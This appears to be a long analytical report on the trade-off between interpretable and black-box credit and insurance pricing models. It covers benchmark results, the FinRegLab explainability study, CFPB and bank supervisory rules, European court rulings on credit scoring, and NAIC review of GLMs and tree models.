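One dataset of 10,000 pre-selected borrowers cannot settle how large the accuracy gap is in general. Skeptric's *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020), a blog post by a data scientist, objects that interpretable models do not win open prediction competitions and that most of the evidence Rudin cites is her own.

*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing a new generation of additive models against black boxes, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues regard this as strong evidence but note that it covers a narrow set of datasets. In their own tests, no interpretable method was consistently best at classification, so an organisation that wants an interpretable model has to try several methods.

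*TabArena* (2025) is less favourable to interpretable models. This public benchmark has 51 tabular datasets, including 30 yes-or-no problems scored by AUC. Its main interpretable entrant is the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that can also include curves for pairs of inputs. The figures below are for versions that the benchmark's developers tuned and combined for the best results.

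| Method | Type | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine | additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |

The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, reflects how often one method beats another. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means winning about 91 per cent of the time. By the same formula, CatBoost's 197-point lead means it should beat the explainable boosting machine on about three in four datasets.

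The last column is more useful for judging the size of the gap. For each method, it gives the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower, averaged over all datasets. For yes-or-no problems, the error is 1 minus the AUC. Suppose the explainable boosting machine has an AUC of 0.80 on some problem, and so an error of 0.20. If the average gaps apply, the best method's error is 14.4 per cent lower, about 0.171, and CatBoost's is about 0.185. CatBoost's AUC is then 0.815 and RealMLP's is 0.817, so the interpretable model trails them by roughly 1.5 AUC points, where a point is 0.01. On an easier problem where its AUC was 0.95, the same percentages would put it only about 0.4 points behind CatBoost.

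Results on individual datasets varied a lot around these averages. The explainable boosting machine was the best method on one dataset, while the tuned and combined version of CatBoost was not the best on any.

The strongest black boxes have improved considerably since then. The leaders are now tabular foundation models, large neural networks that learn from many tables in advance and can then predict on a new one without tuning. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on the same 51 datasets and places the foundation model Kumo-Tabular first. It wins about 95 per cent of its comparisons with other methods, and its average gap to the best is 4.4 per cent. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a ranking that puts LimiX-2, another such model, slightly ahead of it. The claim that complex models bring no benefit on tabular data was easier to defend in 2018, when the main rivals were boosted trees and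 small neural networks.

### Predicting next year's loans

Benchmarks usually test a model on cases from the same period as the training data, but a lender has to predict what will happen to loans it has not yet made. Wang and Perkins tested how much this difference matters in *How Magic a Bullet Is Machine Learning for Credit Analysis?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. They used three-year loans from LendingClub, then the largest online lender of personal loans. For each month from late 2008 to September 2015, they trained logistic regression, random forests (which average many decision trees) and boosted trees on that month's loans. They then predicted defaults among other loans from the same month and loans from later months.

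The machine learning methods clearly beat logistic regression on loans from the same month as the training data, but their advantage shrank on later loans, and logistic regression eventually predicted better. Both the mix of borrowers and the relationship between credit records and default had changed, and the complex models had fitted the old patterns more closely. More training data did not always increase the advantage of machine learning, which in many periods peaked at one to a few thousand loans and then shrank.

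Wang and Perkins describe the overall gain as moderate. But they had only standard credit variables, and they note that a lender with richer data, such as repayment histories on its own earlier loans, might gain substantially more.

### What one AUC point is worth

Differences of this size can be worth a lot of money, even though they look negligible in a results table. Suppose a large lender receives a million applications a year and 5 per cent of applicants would default. It lends $10,000 to each of the 800,000 applicants with the lowest predicted risk, loses $5,000 on each default and earns $500 on each repaid loan. To convert an AUC into numbers of people, suppose also that the risk scores of defaulters and good borrowers follow two bell curves of equal width.

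Raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.81 means the lender accepts about 18,800 of the 50,000 future defaulters instead of about 19,700. It makes the same number of loans, so about 900 good borrowers replace 900 defaulters. Each replacement is worth $5,500 (the loss avoided plus the profit gained), for a total of about $5 million a year.

That is only 0.06 per cent of the $8 billion the lender pays out, but it would cover a software licence and the salaries of a team of analysts. On the same assumptions, a gap of one and a half points, like the one estimated from TabArena, would be worth over $7 million. A credit union with 10,000 applications a year would gain only about $50,000 from one extra point, which is probably not enough to pay an analyst to build and maintain the more complex model. The same gap can therefore justify a black box at a large bank but not at a small lender.

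The real value could be much lower. A better ranking makes money only when it changes a decision, so ranking applicants more accurately is worth nothing if the lender would accept them all anyway, unless the lender also sets prices by risk. The advantage may fade as the model ages, as it did with the LendingClub loans, and retraining and checking the model cost money. The calculation also leaves out the cost of a legal challenge.

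### When many models fit equally well

Rudin explains results like Duke's by the size of the Rashomon set. For a given type of model, the set contains every model f for which

error(f) ≤ error of the best model + ε,

where ε is the difference that the user is willing to ignore.

The set tends to be large when outcomes are hard to predict. People default because they lose a job or fall ill, and a credit file cannot show this in advance. Even the best model in the FICO comparison misclassified about a quarter of applicants. Two models can disagree about many applicants and still make about the same number of mistakes, so many different models can perform almost as well as the best one. On the contest data, a scorecard, boosted trees and a neural network all reached an AUC of about 0.80, which is consistent with this explanation.

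For a large set of good models to include a simple one, at least one good complex model must have a simple counterpart that makes nearly the same predictions. This holds whenever simple models are varied enough that every complex model has such a counterpart. But if the simple models all share a limitation that matters for the problem, even a very large set may contain none.

Suppose that borrowers default when exactly one of two conditions is true, and repay when both or neither are. All four combinations are equally common. Countless neural networks could predict this perfectly, so the set is huge. But every scorecard would have an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing, whatever points it gives to each condition, because the effect of one condition reverses depending on the other. A readable three-line rule list would be perfect, but someone looking only for scorecards would conclude that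 the problem needed a black box. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy in this way when a dataset depends mainly on complicated interactions between inputs, though they remain competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets.

In practice nobody can examine every model in the set, and *Interpretable machine learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists the study of Rashomon sets among ten open technical challenges. Rudin, quoted by Skeptric, advises trying several algorithms and choosing the simplest or most meaningful model if they perform about equally after tuning. If they differ a lot, the user may need a neural network. This advice is more cautious than her statement to the Senate that tabular problems do not benefit from complex models.

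The argument also depends on the choice of ε. If a difference of one AUC point doesn't matter, the Rashomon set for the FICO data clearly includes a scorecard. But the large lender in the example above would give up $5 million a year by ignoring that difference. Rudin has proposed to the Senate that regulators forbid black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless nobody can construct an equally accurate interpretable model. To apply that rule, a regulator would have to decide how large a difference still counts as equal, and lenders of different sizes would have good reason to disagree.

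## Machine learning in lending and the acceptance of after-the-fact explanations

Card issuers used neural networks to detect fraud long before lenders used them to judge loan applications. In 1992, HNC Software, which FICO later bought, launched Falcon, a neural network that flagged suspicious card payments. Regulation B generally does not treat a payment declined at the till as adverse action, so issuers did not have to give cardholders reasons. Lenders do have that duty in underwriting, the decision whether to lend and on what terms, and they moved more slowly there. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study for the non-profit FinRegLab, reports that many lenders hesitated over machine learning or adopted it in forms that gave up much of its value, because they were unsure whether they could trust the models and still comply with the law.

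### How complex models entered underwriting

Upstart, an early user, started in 2012 and had no scorecard to replace. It assesses borrowers for partner banks with machine learning and unusual data such as education and employment history. In 2017 the CFPB gave it a "no-action letter", a statement that the agency did not intend to pursue the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for using its model. Two years later the CFPB published a comparison in which Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower. Upstart ran the comparison itself, and the traditional model lacked both the machine learning and the unusual data, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the algorithm. In 2022 Upstart asked the CFPB to end the letter because it wanted to add variables without waiting for the agency to review them.

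Zest AI sells software that, by its own description in the FinRegLab study, lets existing lenders build and run models that use hundreds of credit attributes. A credit union that cannot afford an analyst to build a complex model can buy one from a vendor, which spreads the cost over many customers. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) reports that smaller institutions often find it advantageous to rely on vendors' experience and systems.

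Figures on adoption are rough. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 per cent of UK financial firms said they used some form of AI. That figure covers every use from fraud detection to office software, so the share using it to decide loans must be lower. In the same survey, 46 per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34 per cent said they understood it completely.

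Many lenders compromised by using a complex model with constraints. In a monotonic model, each constrained input can push the prediction in only one direction. Suppose a lender requires that more missed payments never reduce the predicted risk. When the program builds a tree, it rejects any split that gives the group with more missed payments a lower risk score. It also has to keep later splits from breaking the rule. If a split gives 2 risk points to people with few missed payments and 6 to people with many, the program can use the midpoint, 4, as the maximum for all later branches on the first side and the minimum for all later branches on the second. Because each tree then satisfies the rule, the sum of a thousand trees does too.

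Equifax applied the same idea to a neural network called NeuroDecision, which it announced in 2018. The network is trained so that increasing an input can move the score in only one direction. Equifax can then compare an applicant's value on each input with the best possible value, calculate how many points the applicant loses from the difference, and give the inputs with the largest losses as reasons.

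These constraints prevent the fault Fahner found in unconstrained trees, but they do not make the model readable. They fix the direction of an input's effect, but the size of that effect can still depend on all the other inputs. For example, the fever-and-cough model is monotonic because neither symptom ever lowers the risk, but its feature attributions do not show its only rule.

### The FinRegLab study

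Blattner and Spiess tested whether commercially available tools could explain complex credit models well enough for three legal purposes: giving reasons for refusals, checking for discrimination, and managing model risk. Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures supported the project. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The study masks the companies' names in its results.

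The data came from one of the three national credit bureaus and covered people who applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. The team trained its models on about 313,000 of these applicants and tested them on about 338,000 others. The models predicted whether an applicant would have a serious card delinquency, a bankruptcy or a charge-off within two years.

| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
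| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Large neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 652 | 0.871 |
| Six models built by vendors | 20 to 1,306 | 0.844 to 0.871 |

The boosted trees beat logistic regression by five AUC points, a far larger gap than in the FICO contest. For the large lender in the earlier example, with a million applications a year, raising AUC from 0.82 to 0.87 would be worth about $27 million a year.

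Much of this gap probably does not come from the choice of algorithm. The logistic regression had 44 inputs and the boosted trees had 652, and the team spent little time preparing either set by hand. The vendors' results also suggest this. One vendor used only 20 inputs and a proprietary method designed to be easier to interpret, and another combined four generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. The masking hides which score belongs to which model, but the lowest of the six was 0.844 and the next lowest 0.863. Both simpler designs therefore beat the logistic regression by at least 2.4 points, and at least one came within a point of the best black box. Blattner and Spiess did not try to build the best possible interpretable model or evaluate the value of such models, so their study cannot establish how much accuracy a lender would have to give up.

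### How well the tools explained refusals

For the test on refusals, the team drew 3,000 applicants for whom the boosted trees predicted a risk of default above 10 per cent, and treated them as refused. Five vendors picked the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal, and the team did the same using four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

The team checked the fidelity of these choices, meaning whether the chosen inputs had affected the model's prediction. In the nearest-neighbour test, the team looked for another applicant who closely resembled the refused one on the four chosen inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too. In the perturbation test, the team changed the four inputs, mostly in the applicant's favour, and recorded how often the predicted risk fell below 10 per cent.

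| How the four inputs were chosen | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Refusals reversed, complex models | Refusals reversed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

The best tools passed both tests, and all of them used SHAP to pick the inputs that had raised the applicant's risk most. On complex models, LIME was barely better than chance, and changes based on its explanations slightly raised the predicted risk on average. It did much better on logistic regression, where it reversed more refusals than SHAP, probably because LIME approximates a model with a linear formula and logistic regression is already close to linear.

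A small difference in how a tool used SHAP also affected the results. One vendor ranked inputs by the size of their attribution and ignored the sign, so an input that had strongly helped the applicant could appear among the reasons for refusing her. Someone with one missed payment and an excellent twenty-year credit history might be given "length of credit history" as a reason. With this ranking, the model accepted up to 24 per cent of the neighbours. A lender would have struggled to notice the fault without tests like these.

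The team also measured consistency, meaning how much different tools overlapped in the inputs they picked for the same person. Two of the better SHAP tools agreed on an average of 2.4 inputs out of four on logistic regression, but only 1.8 on the complex models. Blattner and Spiess attribute much of the disagreement to near-duplicate inputs, since a large model may contain separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. But when they grouped the inputs into 14 broader categories, such as credit limit or severe delinquency, agreement on the complex models rose only to about 2.3. Two tools that had passed the fidelity tests could still give an applicant lists that differed in nearly half their reasons.

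Changing the model altered the reasons even more. The boosted trees and the large neural network were almost equally accurate, but for the same refused applicants, the reasons the better SHAP tools selected for the two models overlapped by only 30 per cent. Both explanations can still be right, because models in the same Rashomon set can reach similar predictions by different routes. But the reasons on a notice describe one lender's model and may reveal little about what generally causes people to default.

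In this part of the study, usability meant whether a tool could find changes that would get a refused applicant accepted within a year. The simple models were clearly better at this.

| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Refused applicants accepted after them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% |

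One tool found changes that would get 98 per cent of applicants approved by the boosted trees, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per person. Even for logistic regression, about a quarter of the proposed changes were larger than any observed over a year in the real data. Blattner and Spiess warn against taking this as a case against complex models. A complex model spreads its weight over hundreds of related inputs, which move together in real life. Someone who pays off a card, for example, changes her balance, utilisation and averages at once. The researchers also drew the applicants at random from everyone refused, including people with no realistic chance of approval. Even so, 62 changes are too many to list on a notice.

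No tool performed best at every task. The methods that found accurate reasons for refusals did not necessarily produce useful advice, and in about 35 per cent of cases a vendor's reasons and its advice for the same applicant shared no inputs.

### Good enough for a notice

The fidelity results mattered most to the makers of black boxes. The CFPB commentary leaves lenders largely free to choose how they identify the reasons for a credit decision, whatever kind of model they use. Scorecards had an advantage as long as nobody knew how to get trustworthy reasons from a model with a thousand trees. Once SHAP can supply four defensible reasons, both kinds of model can meet the lender's legal duty, though the scorecard still saves some testing. The lender can then choose on accuracy and cost, and vendors sell the explanation together with the model.

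Rudin objects that such an explanation can be unfaithful to the model. This matters less under US law, because a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. Suppose a model refuses people who have both a short credit history and high card balances, but accepts those with only one of the two. A feature attribution would give the two factors equal weight without showing that the model refuses only the combination, as in the fever and cough example. The lender's notice would list "length of credit history" and "card balances", and both reasons would be accurate.

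The objection is stronger where the attribution picks the wrong inputs. Marques-Silva and Huang showed that an attribution can rank an input with no effect on a particular case above one that decides it. A notice based on such a ranking could leave out a principal reason, which the commentary forbids. The FinRegLab results suggest that this is uncommon with the best tools, but the tests are limited. Real credit data don't include correct attributions to check against, so Blattner and Spiess could only compare the tools with each other, with random choices and with closely correlated inputs. A tool can also score well on the nearest-neighbour test with a wrong answer. If a model uses payments 60 days late and a tool picks payments 30 days late, neighbours matched on the wrong input will usually be refused too. The perturbation test is better at catching this mistake, and the best SHAP tools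 consistently beat the most closely correlated inputs on it.

An average also hides individual errors. If the model accepts 4 per cent of the neighbours, the four reasons given to one refused applicant in 25 omit something that mattered. The law entitles each applicant to accurate reasons, and a lender using SHAP does not know which notices are incomplete. However, the same tools did slightly worse on this test with logistic regression, at 9 per cent, so some of the loss comes from reducing any model to four inputs. With a readable model, the lender can at least check each notice against the formula.

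The study does not cover the notices that applicants receive. The credit bureau required the team to hide the names of some inputs, so the vendors could not translate their choices into the standard phrases used in those notices. Lenders have to use judgment to make that translation, and it loses more information for a model with hundreds of inputs than for one with twelve.

### The CFPB's circulars and the 2026 rule

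In May 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms. It told lenders that they may not use a model to refuse credit if they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for the refusal, however complex the model is. Blattner and Spiess note that the CFPB also reminded lenders that they must validate the accuracy of explanation methods that only approximate the model, but did not specify how. Lenders could therefore still use after-the-fact explanations if they validated them.

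In a second circular, in September 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to choose the closest item on Regulation B's checklist of sample reasons if the real reason was something else. This matters most when models use unusual data, because the real reasons for a lending decision may not resemble the traditional credit factors on the list.

The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders lost an explicit warning about validating their explanations, but their duty to give reasons did not change, because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, not the circulars. The official commentary also requires that reasons accurately describe the factors scored, which covers most of what the CFPB said in 2023.

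The CFPB then changed Regulation B. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency published the new rule on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. The rule removes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these three changes concerns the duty to give reasons.

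The effects test, also called disparate impact, bears on the choice of model. Under it, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory alternative could reasonably meet. The National Consumer Law Center's critique, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, traces the test in the regulation back to 1977. Lenders traditionally complied by looking for the inputs that contributed most to a disparity and dropping or altering them, which is easier with a model they can read. The CFPB had already abandoned the test in practice. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) cites a report to Congress that spring in which the CFPB said it now looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

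This may have weakened the case for interpretable models less than it seems. In the FinRegLab study, dropping the few inputs that vendors recommended removing made the models much less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches for models with smaller disparities worked far better and did not require a person to interpret the model. The complex models also generally had smaller disparities than the simple ones. Lenders also cannot be sure that the test is gone. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

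### What bank supervisors expect

Banks also answer to supervisors for model risk management, the checks expected on the models they rely on. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out these checks in April 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. They wanted qualified people who had not built a model to challenge its design, and documentation that would let an outsider understand how it worked. Supervisors did not ban complex models, but a scorecard was much easier to get through this review.

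On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the independent challenge and the principle, present since 2011, that a model's risk rises with its complexity. A bank that chooses boosted trees therefore still takes on more work than one that keeps its scorecard.

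In other respects the new guidance makes a black box easier to defend. The agencies say that examining the underlying theory may be important when a bank validates a model's design, but they accept that "interpretability measures", which presumably include tools like SHAP, or comparison with other models may be more practical in some cases. They therefore treat interpretability as one way to check a model and do not require the model itself to be interpretable. They also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance, although they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices resulting from poor control of models. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They describe the continued use of models as essential to keeping banks competitive.

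OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also rescinds 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, a withdrawal that received less attention. Blattner and Spiess had cited that guidance for the expectation that every relationship in an underwriting model should have an intuitive, defensible link to default risk. Developers can meet this expectation with a scorecard of twelve factors, but hardly with 652 inputs and all their interactions. The guidance probably gave readable credit models more direct support than any other US supervisory text.

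SR 26-2 still covers boosted trees and ordinary neural networks, but not generative AI, which includes language models, or agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. The agencies consider generative and agentic AI too new and fast-changing, and leave banks to control them through their general risk management. Stanley argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) that banks must still address the risks. The OCC announced in the same bulletin that the agencies would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including these newer kinds, but they do not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

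Regulators now ask about AI in routine bank examinations, according to a June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). On November 4 the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the agency's expanded term for artificial intelligence (EconoTimes, *OCC Issues Framework on Banks’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

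### The European rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

European courts have used data protection law to ask for more than US regulators have. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and it entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Credit agencies could argue that these rules did not apply to them, because they only calculated a score and the bank made the decision.

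A lender refused a loan to a German applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so an agency in that position cannot leave the explanation to the lender.

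In February 2025, the Court spelled out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn the personal data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have led to a different result might be sufficient.

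Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a business secret. The Court rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. In the US, a lender can withhold the points it assigns and its cut-off score from the applicant without seeking anyone's approval.

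These rulings put more pressure on secret models than on complex ones. A company can rerun a black box on altered data and report what changes, just as it can with a scorecard. The scorecard gives a shorter answer. In the earlier invented example, the lender could tell the refused applicant that lower card balances and no new applications would have got her accepted. With boosted trees, the lender could calculate the effect of any one change, but the FinRegLab study found that a few changes often make little difference. The Court did not require companies to find a realistic route to acceptance, so a complex model can probably still comply. The EU AI Act also classes credit scoring as high-risk, which adds separate duties.

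SCHUFA has since moved towards a readable model. In 2025 it announced a new score that adds up points for twelve criteria. Consumers can look up their points and total them themselves. The rulings were probably not the only cause, since German campaigners had been demanding an open SCHUFA score for years. FICO, which faces no comparable right of access in the US, still publishes only the approximate weights of five kinds of information.

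## Insurance pricing formulas that regulators must approve

US car and home insurers face a stricter review of their models than lenders do. Lenders explain individual refusals, and bank supervisors check how a bank manages its models without approving each one. In most states, insurers must give a regulator the pricing formula itself, and in some they cannot charge a new price until the regulator accepts it. If inspection keeps models readable, the effect should be visible in insurance pricing.

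### How states review rates

Each state regulates its own insurance market, and rating laws typically require that rates not be "inadequate, excessive, or unfairly discriminatory". An inadequate rate is too low to cover claims and costs, and an excessive one is too high for the risk. Broadly, a rate is unfairly discriminatory if two customers pay different prices without a matching difference in expected costs. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their work, lists each state's rate filing system in *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025).

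| System | When the insurer may use a new rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | once the state approves it, or fails to reject it in time | California, car and home |
| File and use | once the insurer has filed it; the state can reject it later | Texas, most lines |
| Use and file | at once, if the insurer files it soon afterwards | Illinois, car and home (10 days) |
| No file | at once, if the insurer keeps records for inspection | Wyoming, competitive markets |

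The lighter systems still carry some risk for insurers. In Florida, a car insurer that uses a rate before filing it must refund the excess premium if the state finds the rate excessive. Many states exempt large commercial policies from filing.

The NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020) is the main guide to reviewing the models behind these rates, though it doesn't change any state's law. It lists what a reviewer should establish: where the data came from, how the insurer built and tested the model, whether each characteristic is related to expected costs, and how much existing customers' premiums will change. Its appendix on the industry's standard model contains 79 items, according to an NAIC presentation (2021). Reviewers need some of these items to begin a review and ask for others only if they have serious concerns.

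### A base rate and a table of factors

Insurers used to work out each rating factor separately, which counts the same risk twice when characteristics are correlated. Suppose young drivers cost $1,000 a year in claims, everyone else costs $500, and the age of the car makes no difference. Half of all cars are old, but young people drive 80 per cent of the old cars and only 20 per cent of the new ones. Old cars then cost $900 on average and new ones $600. An insurer that looks at one characteristic at a time would double the price for young drivers and add 50 per cent for old cars. A young driver with an old car would then pay three times the lowest price, even though their claims cost only twice as much as those of the drivers who pay it.

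A generalized linear model (GLM) estimates all the factors together, so in this example it would find that old cars need no surcharge. Most predictive models in US car and home insurance pricing are GLMs. The usual version is

log(expected cost) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the customer has a certain characteristic and 0 if not, and the program finds the β values that best fit past claims. Because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, the insurer can turn the model into a base rate and a table of factors. With invented numbers, and leaving out expenses and profit:

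| Item | β | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 6.215 | $500 |
| Driver aged 19 | 0.588 | 1.80 |
| One claim in the past three years | 0.223 | 1.25 |
| Drives to work | 0.095 | 1.10 |
| Good credit-based insurance score | −0.105 | 0.90 |

The customer's price is 500 × 1.80 × 1.25 × 1.10 × 0.90, or about $1,114. Without the claim, it would be $891, which anyone with the table can work out.

### Checking the formula line by line

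A GLM with 12 characteristics of 10 levels each prices a trillion combinations using a base rate and 120 factors. Unless the insurer has added factors for particular combinations, a reviewer who reads those 121 numbers has seen the whole formula.

Reviewers can also dispute a single number. At a meeting recorded in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force August 11, 2025, Minutes* (2025), Michael McKenney, a Pennsylvania regulator, asked how insurers should price customers whose data are missing. If a characteristic earns some people a factor of 0.97 and everyone else 1.00, it is unclear whether 1.00 is neutral for these customers. Roosevelt Mosley, an actuary speaking at the request of an insurers' trade association, preferred the average, which is 0.985 if the two groups are equal in size. On a $1,200 premium, the difference between 1.00 and 0.985 is $18. Pennsylvania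 had drafted a regulation that would make insurers ask customers for the missing facts.

In *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?* (2026), NAIC reviewers Perez and Kloese built a mock filing with 30 flaws to show what such a review can catch. They generated a million imaginary policies, added 100 random characteristics, and kept the three that looked most predictive by chance. They labelled these as purchases of Fender guitars, actuarial seminars and Coldplay tickets. The mock insurer surcharges people who bought Coldplay tickets, and applies the same surcharge to everyone whose purchases are unknown. Both faults are visible in the factor table, and the insurer could fix them by setting those rows to 1.00.

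A test of overall accuracy could easily miss such faults. In *Non-GLM Model Documentation*, Kloese, Yu and Perez (2024) added the two most promising of 100 columns of random numbers to a GLM and found that the model's chart of predicted against actual costs still looked acceptable.

The review still takes time and skill. Filings can run to thousands of pages, and many state insurance departments have no actuary of their own. When Perez and Kloese gave the mock filing to four language models from 2025, the models found between 2 and 14 of the 30 flaws. After the reviewers made their questions more specific, the models found between 10 and 14.

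Regulators didn't always see the GLM as the simple option. The 2020 white paper calls GLM output harder to interpret than the older one-factor tables. In a talk to actuaries, Veilleux and Béraud-Sudreau (2021) listed "Regulatory acceptance (eventually)" among the GLM's strengths. Insurers now benefit from using a GLM partly because reviewers have had years to get used to it.

### How reviewers treat boosted trees

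Some insurers filed more complex models before any guidance existed. By the end of 2021, NAIC staff had reviewed additive models, collections of trees, and neural networks that mostly scored images, according to Kloese's *Random Forest Models* (2021). The NAIC then extended its guidance to random forests and boosted trees in *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), and to additive models in a 2023 appendix. State practice varies, but the Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions' *Predictive Modeling Checklist*, for example, names both kinds of tree model.

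Under the trees appendix, a reviewer may ask the insurer for:

- the number of trees and the reason for it, with a preference for fewer trees if accuracy is similar;
- the maximum depth of each tree, where eight or more successive questions counts as extremely high;
- a plot of each characteristic's effect, for which SHAP is acceptable, and a rational explanation of that effect;
- five to ten sample customers, with enough detail to reproduce their results;
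- the complete model, as tree diagrams, if-then statements or a table of every combination of characteristics.

After-the-fact explanations are therefore acceptable in insurance too, but insurers submit them in addition to the full model. The regulator can then see the model, but it is still complex. A reviewer can follow one customer through a thousand trees, but Kloese and colleagues say that auditing the prices of an insurer's whole customer base would be extremely difficult.

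Insurers make the same complaint. In a July 2025 letter published with the NAIC's *2026 Proposed Charges* (2025), the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) questioned what regulators would do with thousands of trees, which might offer "no added value and insight". It also said that companies cannot practically adjust individual factors in such models as they can in a GLM. If a regulator objects to one surcharge, an insurer can change one row of a GLM but may have to retrain a boosted model.

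The request for a rational explanation has also been controversial. NAMIC, which represents mutual insurers, argued that an early draft of the white paper had no legal basis for requiring causal or intuitive explanations. Under the trees appendix, insurers need not prove causation, but reviewers may look harder at a characteristic nobody can explain.

Additive models are easier to review. Kloese and colleagues advise checking first whether each curve's shape fits the insurer's explanation, and focusing less on the mathematics behind it. Yet in 2021 Veilleux and Béraud-Sudreau listed "regulatory concerns" as a drawback of additive models, so readability alone did not make a model acceptable.

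On November 4, 2025, the NAIC's actuarial task force adopted a manual for the staff who review models on behalf of states. These staff do not recommend approval or rejection, and under the draft released by the NAIC (2025) they would work mainly on the 20 largest insurance groups and on vendors active in at least ten states. This gives small state departments access to expertise they lack, which makes complex models easier to inspect. In July 2026, however, NCOIL (2026), an organisation of state legislators, re-adopted a model bill that would let insurers use new car and home rates before filing them. If a state switched from prior approval to this system, reviewers would still see the formula, but only after customers had started paying the new prices.

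### Selling readable models

Rudin saw no clear business model in selling a rule that anyone can copy. Akur8, founded in 2018, instead sells software that builds such rules. An actuary working by hand must choose which characteristics to include and the shape of each one's effect, and every change shifts the other factors. Akur8 automates this work with a proprietary method, but the result is an ordinary factor table.

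In a talk to regulators, Akur8 (2022) described the method as a GLM with a penalty. The program maximises

fit to past claims − penalty on the factors,

so a factor stays near the average unless there are enough data to justify a difference. Akur8 compares this to credibility weighting, a long-established actuarial method, in which

estimate = Z × group's own average + (1 − Z) × overall average, with Z = n / (n + k).

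Here n is the number of observations in the group and k is a constant estimated from the data. Suppose k is 100, the overall average cost is $500 and the group's average is $900. With 25 observations, Z is 0.2 and the estimate is $580. With 900 observations, Z is 0.9 and the estimate is $860.

The actuary decides how strong the penalty should be. In one example, Akur8 compared two versions of a model on the Gini index, which measures how well a model separates high risks from low ones. One version scored 20.5 per cent with a driver-age curve that changed direction once, and the other scored 21 per cent with a curve that changed direction more than nine times. Akur8 warned that the second might be actuarially inappropriate despite its better score. An insurer that took this advice would give up a little accuracy for a curve it could defend.

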